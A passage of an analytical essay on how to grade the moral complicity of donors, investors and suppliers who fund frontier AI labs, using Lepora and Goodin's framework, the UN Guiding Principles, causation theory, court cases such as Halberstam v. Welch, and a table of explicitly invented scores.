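A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The proposal did not delay any particular OpenAI model.

There is no public evidence that an investor asked for any of this. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own decision, and none of the four reports mentions a request from a shareholder. People who bought in the offering can't have asked for it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the October prospectus already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its risk section. Earlier investors could have asked in private, but nobody has said they did.

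An investor gets no credit for a safeguard that the lab would have adopted without her. If she demanded a six-week delay that Anthropic had already decided on, her condition would make no more difference than earmarking her money for chips that it was going to buy anyway.

Shareholders could still have made the delay expensive by selling, but the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Part of the rise came from funds that track the global indexes of the index company MSCI, which had to buy because MSCI was adding Anthropic that day. It is still useful for managers to know that they can announce a delay without the share price collapsing.

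Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check when pretraining was due to start, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. An investor with enough leverage could ask for this kind of outside check. Lenders routinely require borrowers to have their accounts independently audited, and investors could require the same for a lab's safety promises.

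### What leverage obliges an investor to do

Lepora and Goodin ask how much someone contributed to a wrong. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, focus more on what a company should do about it now. They aren't legally binding, but many governments and investors use them as a standard.

Under the Principles, a company can cause harm to people's rights, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company that contributes should stop, use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm, and help put things right for the victims. A company that is only linked should still use its leverage, and if it has too little, it should try to get more, for example by acting with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after asking whether leaving would make things worse for the people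 at risk.

Leverage here means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. It determines what an investor has to do next, not whether she has contributed, so an investor with a lot of leverage has more to do than one with none, even if their past contributions were equal.

Lepora and Goodin don't include leverage among the ingredients of contribution. On their formula alone, SoftBank's grade depends on what its money and its deadline did, not on whether it asked for safety tests. The Guiding Principles do consider leverage, so SoftBank's failure to use it for safety would be a fault in itself if OpenAI was endangering people.

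The two approaches also give more similar results as time passes. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised the campaign group BankTrack that a bank which knows its client is doing harm, and keeps failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, could eventually go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. Such a bank resembles the investor who can reclaim her money but leaves it with a reckless lab.

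The UN office has since applied the Principles to technology. In a 2021 briefing, its B-Tech project asked investors in technology companies to look for human rights risks in a company's business model as well as in particular products, and to use their influence over the companies they own. An investor in a frontier lab might then ask whether racing rivals to build more powerful models is itself dangerous, as well as whether the latest model passed its tests.

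Under the Guiding Principles, the best time to set conditions is at the start, because a company can already reduce or increase risks when it draws up its contracts. A funder of AI also usually has the most leverage then. Anthropic's first investors could have asked for safety commitments when the company had no other money, whereas those who bought in the offering had to accept the terms in the prospectus.

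The Principles thus encourage funders to do what a simple reading of planning role would penalise. The Principles are right. If asking for safety tests could make investors count as plan-makers, they would have a reason not to ask, which would protect their moral records but put the public at greater risk. Glover made the same objection to people who keep themselves blameless while others suffer for it.

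But an investor can't use engagement as a permanent excuse. Under the Principles, one who stays while the harm continues should be able to show her efforts to reduce it, and should accept the financial and reputational damage if that isn't enough. The Belgian section of MSF stayed in the Rwandan camps to reduce the leaders' control over the aid, and decided to leave when it saw how little had changed. An investor in an AI lab could set herself a similar test before she pays, by writing down what she expects her influence to change and by when.

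## Can the dimensions be combined into one grade?

A donor's gift may be hard to replace but reach the lab years before anything dangerous exists, while a late investor's money may arrive shortly before a dangerous model but make almost no difference. To say which funder is more complicit, a critic has to decide how much weight to give each dimension.

Lepora and Goodin's formula partly answers this question by multiplying responsibility, badness and contribution. But contribution itself has six ingredients, and two funders of the same lab differ mainly in those and in what they knew.

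### What Lepora and Goodin specify

In the chapter of *On complicity and compromise* that introduces the formula, Lepora and Goodin call blame "a function of four things", meaning that some rule turns the four into one result. They then state that rule. For the contribution factor, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives no rule, only the letter f in front of the six ingredients. Lepora and Goodin seem to have left readers to combine the six by judgement.

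The combined grade must be zero when centrality is zero, because an act that could never make a difference is not a contribution. But the grade can't be the product of all six ingredients. The doctor who prescribed the sleeping drug had no part in planning the affair, so multiplying by his planning role would mean that he contributed nothing. It makes more sense for planning role and responsiveness to raise a contributor's grade when they are present. Most funders score low on both, and timing adds little of its own, which leaves centrality, proximity and irreversibility to combine.

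In their précis of the book, also called *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin write that contributions "can be graded on many axes" and compare them "other things being equal". This is enough to rank two funders when one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension, but not when each scores higher on a different dimension.

### Four invented funders

Suppose four funders back the same lab or very similar ones. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are purely illustrative:

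- A donor pays for the lab's first year, when hardly anyone else is willing to.
- A seed investor buys shares in a new lab that every venture fund wants to back.
- A late investor buys $1 billion of shares in a public offering.
- A supplier sells the lab chips and has promised it money as they are installed, but the lab hasn't drawn the money yet.

| Funder | Centrality | Proximity | Irreversibility | Knowledge | All four multiplied | First three averaged, then multiplied by knowledge |
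|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed donor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.27 |
| Seed investor | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.012 | 0.19 |
| Late investor | 0.005 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.48 |
| Supplier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.122 | 0.51 |

Knowledge stands in for the whole responsibility factor, since all four acted freely. Both rules multiply by it, as the blame formula requires.

Only one of the six possible pairs of funders can be ranked without choosing a rule for combining the dimensions. The donor is more complicit than the seed investor because her money is harder to replace and their other scores are the same.

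The supplier ranks first under both rules. Multiplying all four scores puts the late investor last, with about a thirtieth of the donor's score, while averaging the first three puts her above both seed funders, with nearly twice the donor's score.

### Why the late investor moves

Averaging lets a high score on one dimension make up for a very low score on another. The late investor's first three scores add up to 1.605, but her centrality score is only 0.005. If her centrality were zero, her grade would still be 0.48. On Lepora and Goodin's account, she would then have contributed nothing, so averaging breaks the one condition they clearly impose.

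Multiplying the scores also gives a result with a natural interpretation, which the average lacks. The product of centrality, the probability of the wrong and the chance that the funder won't withdraw in time is the chance that the lab endangers people because of her.

The average also depends heavily on each dimension's weight. If irreversibility counts double, the late investor scores 0.59 and the supplier 0.50, so a buyer whose money made almost no difference ranks as the most complicit of the four. The equivalent change in a product is to square the irreversibility score. The supplier then falls to 0.06 and the donor ranks first, but the late investor is still last.

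Another possible rule is to multiply the lowest of the three contribution scores by the knowledge score, on the principle that a contribution is only as strong as its weakest dimension. The supplier would then score 0.27, the donor 0.12, the seed investor 0.04 and the late investor 0.0045, the same order as multiplying all the scores gives.

Multiplication also has a drawback, because a zero on any dimension makes the whole grade zero. Suppose a funder could reclaim all her money at any time and undo its effects. If that made her irreversibility score zero, she would get no blame even if she left the money in place and the lab used it to endanger people. The score therefore has to measure how likely she is to leave the money there, not whether she could take it back. The supplier's 0.5 means there is an even chance that it will withhold the money in time. Google's and AMD's conditions had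 nothing to do with safety, and both companies paid early, so a real supplier's score might be close to 1. A score of 1 would double the invented supplier's grade to 0.24.

Multiplying is easier to defend than averaging, at least for the contribution factor.

### Should taking part count by itself?

Some people will still feel that the average is fairer to the seed funders, because the late investor knew much more and invested anyway. A serious philosophical position supports this view. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* describes the common worry that a person may be highly responsible for a group's wrong even though her causal contribution was very small or imperceptible. Lawson (2013) goes further in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, arguing that people are blameworthy for a collective harm insofar as they knowingly participate in it, whether or not they contribute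 to it causally.

If Lawson is right, the late investor can't defend herself by pointing to her very low centrality. But averaging the dimensions is a poor way to reflect this, because it raises or lowers her grade according to proximity and irreversibility, which have nothing to do with whether she took part. It would be better to add a separate term for knowing participation, as Lepora and Goodin do for shared purpose.

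Suppose each funder's grade is the product of the four scores plus a participation term, equal to 0.05 times her knowledge. The supplier then scores 0.167, the donor 0.104, the late investor 0.048 and the seed investor 0.032. The late investor passes the seed investor at any participation weight above about 0.02, but she needs a weight of more than 0.16 to pass the donor. So whether a replaceable early investor or a well-informed late one is more complicit depends almost entirely on whether taking part matters in itself. That is an ethical disagreement, and better estimates of the probabilities would not resolve it.

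Collins and de Haan's *Interconnected Blameworthiness* distinguishes the scope of a person's blame, meaning which harms she is to blame for, from its degree. On their account, the scope widens when the members of a group share intentions, influence one another and have common knowledge of what they are doing. A few large funds that agree to anchor a round, and whose names reassure other investors, have much more influence on one another than ten thousand strangers who buy shares through their brokers. Each of those funds may therefore have to answer for some of the harm done with the others' money, even if its own money was easy to replace.

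### Counting the same thing twice

Multiplying makes double counting worse, because every overlapping factor lowers the grade again. Proximity is the factor most likely to overlap. On Lepora and Goodin's looser description, centrality already includes the probability of the wrong, so proximity should be dropped. The donor then scores 0.28 and the supplier 0.135, and the donor becomes the most complicit of the four.

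Knowledge can also overlap with proximity, and this overlap is easier to miss. Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what the agent could reasonably have expected, so the donor's 0.3 for proximity should reflect the evidence available when she gave. That evidence was thin, which is partly why the number is low. If she then gets 0.4 for knowledge because the evidence was thin, the same thin evidence has lowered her grade twice.

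A driver who takes a bend too fast, knowing that there is a 1% chance of hitting someone, does something less bad than if the chance were 50%. But nobody would excuse him a second time for not knowing that he would hit anyone, because he knew the risk. Similarly, a donor who read OpenAI's announcement and correctly judged the danger to be small but real was fully informed about the risk she took. If all four funders score 1 for knowledge, the donor gets 0.21 and the supplier 0.135.

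The knowledge score is still useful for funders who had some excuse for misjudging the risk. Suppose a careful person would have put the chance of the wrong at 10%, but a donor put it at 1%, partly because the founders misled her a little and partly because she asked few questions. Her contribution should depend on the 10%, and the knowledge score can then reduce her blame for the part of her mistake that wasn't her fault.

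These corrections change who ranks first but not the bottom of the table. Dropping proximity, irreversibility or knowledge from the product leaves the seed investor third and the late investor last, and only dropping centrality would change those ranks.

### How exact are the scores?

The obvious objection to combining the dimensions arithmetically is that nobody knows the numbers. Hugo Slim, a scholar of humanitarian ethics, noted the "penchant for formulas" in Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise*. He found the resulting framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help people think through their predicament (Slim 2013).

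One way to test the complaint is to ask how wrong the scores would have to be to change the order. Suppose each score could be too high or too low by a factor of up to 1.5, so that the true value of a score estimated at 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.45. The product of four such scores could then be wrong by a factor of about five (1.5⁴).

That uncertainty is far too large to separate the supplier from the donor, whose scores differ by a factor of only 1.4, so the scores can't support a claim that the supplier is 45% more to blame. The donor's score, however, is 31 times the late investor's. Even if every error raised the donor's score and lowered the late investor's, correcting them could shrink that ratio by a factor of about 25, which would still leave the donor slightly ahead.

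But the estimate of the late investor's centrality could easily be wrong by much more than that, because it rests on guesses about how easily others would have replaced her and how badly the lab needed the money. She would match the donor if her centrality were about 0.16 instead of 0.005. That isn't plausible for an ordinary fund in a popular public offering, but it could be for an investor whom others copy or one who rescues a funding round that is about to fail.

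A critic can use Lepora and Goodin's terms, such as "definitely essential" and "potentially essential", instead of numbers, but still has to combine the dimensions. Calling one funder's part "major" and another's "minor" combines them in a way that readers can't see. Numbers make the assumptions easier to dispute. If Jaan Tallinn thinks his centrality was 0.1 and a critic thinks it was 0.4, at least they know what they disagree about.

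Goodin (2013), in *Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's "On Complicity & Compromise"*, suggests a modest use for the scheme. He recalls that Lepora had grown wary of the compromises aid work required and took time off to look for a framework to help her decide "how much was too much". An aid worker asking that question needs to know roughly where she stands and what would make it worse, but not whether she is more complicit than a colleague in another country.

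### What other reviewers questioned

Most of the other published responses concern the book's cases. In one case, a doctor treats a prisoner so that he is fit for more torture. Lepora and Goodin think she may do it if he wants her to. In *Complicity and torture*, the philosopher Henry Shue (2016) accepts their general view that it can be right to be complicit if one can reasonably expect to reduce the wrong that the victims suffer. But he doubts that it applies to the CIA's methods. Those methods aimed to break down the prisoner's mind, so the doctor couldn't rely on what he said he wanted. The authorities also kept prisoners disoriented, wouldn't have let one doctor get to know a patient, and controlled the situation so completely that she would have had no room to act independently.

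Lepora and Goodin replied in the same journal, again under the title *On complicity and compromise*. They conceded that such a patient might fail the usual tests of whether he can decide for himself, but thought that refusing his request on that ground would victimise him further by leaving him without support. It might also reinforce the torturers' message that he was as helpless as a child, and the doctor would then be complicit in the torture because she refused to treat him.

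Shue's last objection is the most relevant to funders, because an investor who says she bought into a lab to make it safer also needs some room to act. If she has none, her justification is weaker, but her grade stays the same.

Philippe Calain, a doctor who has worked for MSF, was more admiring. In his *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* (2016), he called the book "dense, utterly precise and rewarding". He warned that readers new to humanitarian ethics might at first be disconcerted to see aid work used to illustrate theories of complicity, but he thought the choice made sense because humanitarian workers often face ethical problems that leave them with a distressing sense of complicity.

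A review of Gregory Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* recommends Lepora and Goodin's book as a better place for non-philosophers to start. The reviewer thinks the key question for any study of complicity is what counts as contributing to another person's wrong, and gives the example of a dealer who sells an assassin a rifle when other dealers would have sold him a similar one. The dealer made a difference to the killing in one sense but not in another.

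### Does causation come in degrees?

The rifle dealer example raises a more basic objection to grading. Perhaps an act is either a cause of a wrong or not, with no degrees in between.

Alex Kaiserman, a philosopher at Oxford, surveys the debate in "'More of a Cause'" (2018) and distinguishes two ways of measuring how much an act contributed to an outcome. Dependence measures assume that causes make a difference, so they measure how far the outcome depended on the act. Production measures assume that causes are jointly sufficient for an outcome, so they measure the act's share of what produced it.

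Much of the argument about early and late funders comes from using different measures. A fund that buys $1 billion of shares supplies a thousand times as much money as a donor who gives $1 million, so the fund contributes far more on a simple production measure. It may contribute far less on a measure of dependence, such as centrality, because the lab could have done without its money. Critics who quote the size of late investors' cheques are probably thinking of production.

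Kaiserman himself argues in "Partial Liability" (2017) that someone who commits a civil wrong should have to pay for a loss only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed to causing it.

Carolina Sartorio argues the opposite in "More of a Cause?" (2020), which was prompted by claims that fighters who contribute more to an unjust threat are liable to suffer more harm in defence against it. She doubts that causes differ in how much they cause. A simple case shows why someone might agree with her. Suppose three drops of a poison are fatal and two are harmless. Ann puts two drops in the victim's tea, and Bob, acting separately, adds one. Each of them caused the death, since the victim would have lived if either had added nothing. Ann used twice as much poison, so it seems natural to say that she contributed twice as much, but it is hard to say what more she did to cause the death.

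Victor Tadros reaches a mostly sceptical conclusion for different reasons. In "Causal Contributions and Liability" (2018), he considers several things that might make one contribution to a threat larger than another, and finds that they either don't matter morally or matter too little to make an important difference to how much defensive harm a person is liable to suffer. In "Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility" (2017), Sara Bernstein sets out what she calls the moral difference puzzle. She argues that leading theories of causation can't capture the causal differences we rely on when we compare people's responsibility for an outcome.

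These objections are less serious for Lepora and Goodin than they may seem. Centrality is a probability, so it comes in degrees even if causation doesn't. A person deciding whether to fund a lab doesn't yet know whether her money will cause anything, but she can still compare a 7% chance that it will make the difference with a 0.1% chance. It would be strange to think that this comparison had no moral importance.

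The reply works only for judgements made in advance. If a lab has already caused a disaster and investigators somehow know that it could not have done so without two particular funders, Sartorio might say that both caused the disaster and that neither caused it more. Lepora and Goodin avoid the problem by refusing to grade with hindsight. Tadros's argument is mainly about how much harm people may inflict on someone to stop a threat. Even if he is right about that, a funder could still deserve more criticism for a 7% risk than for a 0.1% risk.

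If three people separately put a fatal dose in someone's tea, the centrality of each would also be low if the others were very likely to go through with it. But each is trying to kill the victim, so they are co-principals, like Glover's hired killer, and the contribution factor doesn't apply to them.

Dyson (2022) argues in *The Contribution of Complicity* that under English law, someone who assists or encourages a crime must make a significant contribution to it, but the crime need not have depended on that contribution. Someone who procures a crime must have caused it, in the sense that it would not have happened otherwise. A funder who persuaded a lab's managers to skip their safety tests would be closer to a procurer than one who only supplied money.

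### How judges weigh several factors

Courts often have to combine considerations of this kind, and they do so without a formula. The leading American example is *Halberstam v. Welch*, decided by a federal appeals court in Washington in 1983. Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, shot and killed Michael Halberstam, a cardiologist who had found Welch in his house. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, had lived with him for five years. She typed letters and kept the accounts for his sales of stolen goods. She was not at the house, and there was no evidence that she had known about the killing or wanted it.

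The court held that Hamilton was liable along with Welch for aiding and abetting him. To decide whether help is substantial enough for that, it used six factors:

- the nature of the wrongful act
- the amount and kind of help
- whether the defendant was present
- her relationship to the wrongdoer
- her state of mind
- how long she helped

Most of these factors have a counterpart in Lepora and Goodin's scheme. The amount of help is close to centrality, presence is a crude version of proximity, and state of mind covers knowledge and shared purpose. Their scheme has nothing quite like the relationship between the parties, although that relationship might matter for an investor who is also the lab's main supplier.

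Some factors favored Hamilton. She had been absent from every burglary, and her bookkeeping may not have mattered much to any one of them. But the judges thought her help added up over five years to an essential part of the operation, and that helping for so long showed she wanted it to succeed. They looked at the whole series of burglaries instead of asking how much her letters had contributed to the one in which Halberstam died.

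In 2016 Congress passed a law that allows victims to sue people who aid terrorists, and named *Halberstam* as the proper framework. The Supreme Court applied that framework in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An ISIS gunman had killed a man in an Istanbul nightclub, and the man's relatives sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, saying the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms and did too little to remove it. A federal appeals court had gone through the six factors and allowed the claim to continue, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it.

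Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that lower courts shouldn't treat the factors as a checklist. The factors are meant to identify people who consciously and culpably took part in someone else's wrong. He explained that weaker evidence of knowledge requires stronger evidence of substantial help, and vice versa. The platforms had treated ISIS like any other user, and almost nothing connected them with this particular attack, so the relatives would have needed very strong evidence that the platforms meant to help.

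The relatives also said that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS. Thomas replied that their complaint gave no amount, and that it might have been only $50. An allegation that Google gave money to a terrorist group was not enough without some idea of the amount.

This sliding scale resembles multiplication more than averaging. A defendant who knew everything but gave no real help isn't liable, and neither is one who gave a lot of help without knowing what it was for. Between those extremes, more knowledge makes up for less help, and vice versa. If the scale were an average, perfect knowledge could make someone liable for doing nothing. Thomas didn't present the scale as a formula, though, and might well have objected to treating it as one.

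Judges can avoid false precision because they only have to decide about one defendant, not rank several. But their decisions are hard to predict. The appeals court and the Supreme Court applied the same six factors to the same allegations and reached opposite conclusions.

Courts also postpone much of the grading. Hamilton was liable for the full $5.7 million judgment, although Welch had pulled the trigger. In criminal cases, as Capps points out, the law leaves differences in culpability between principal and accomplice to sentencing. Grading funders by how much they contributed is therefore more like sentencing than deciding guilt.

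*Halberstam* may be most useful for judging repeat investors. Hamilton couldn't escape liability by pointing out how little each letter had mattered. An investor who funded every round of a reckless lab could score close to zero each time, because each round had plenty of other buyers. A judge who followed *Halberstam* would probably consider all her investments together, asking what they had done for the lab over the years and whether she had known what she was supporting.
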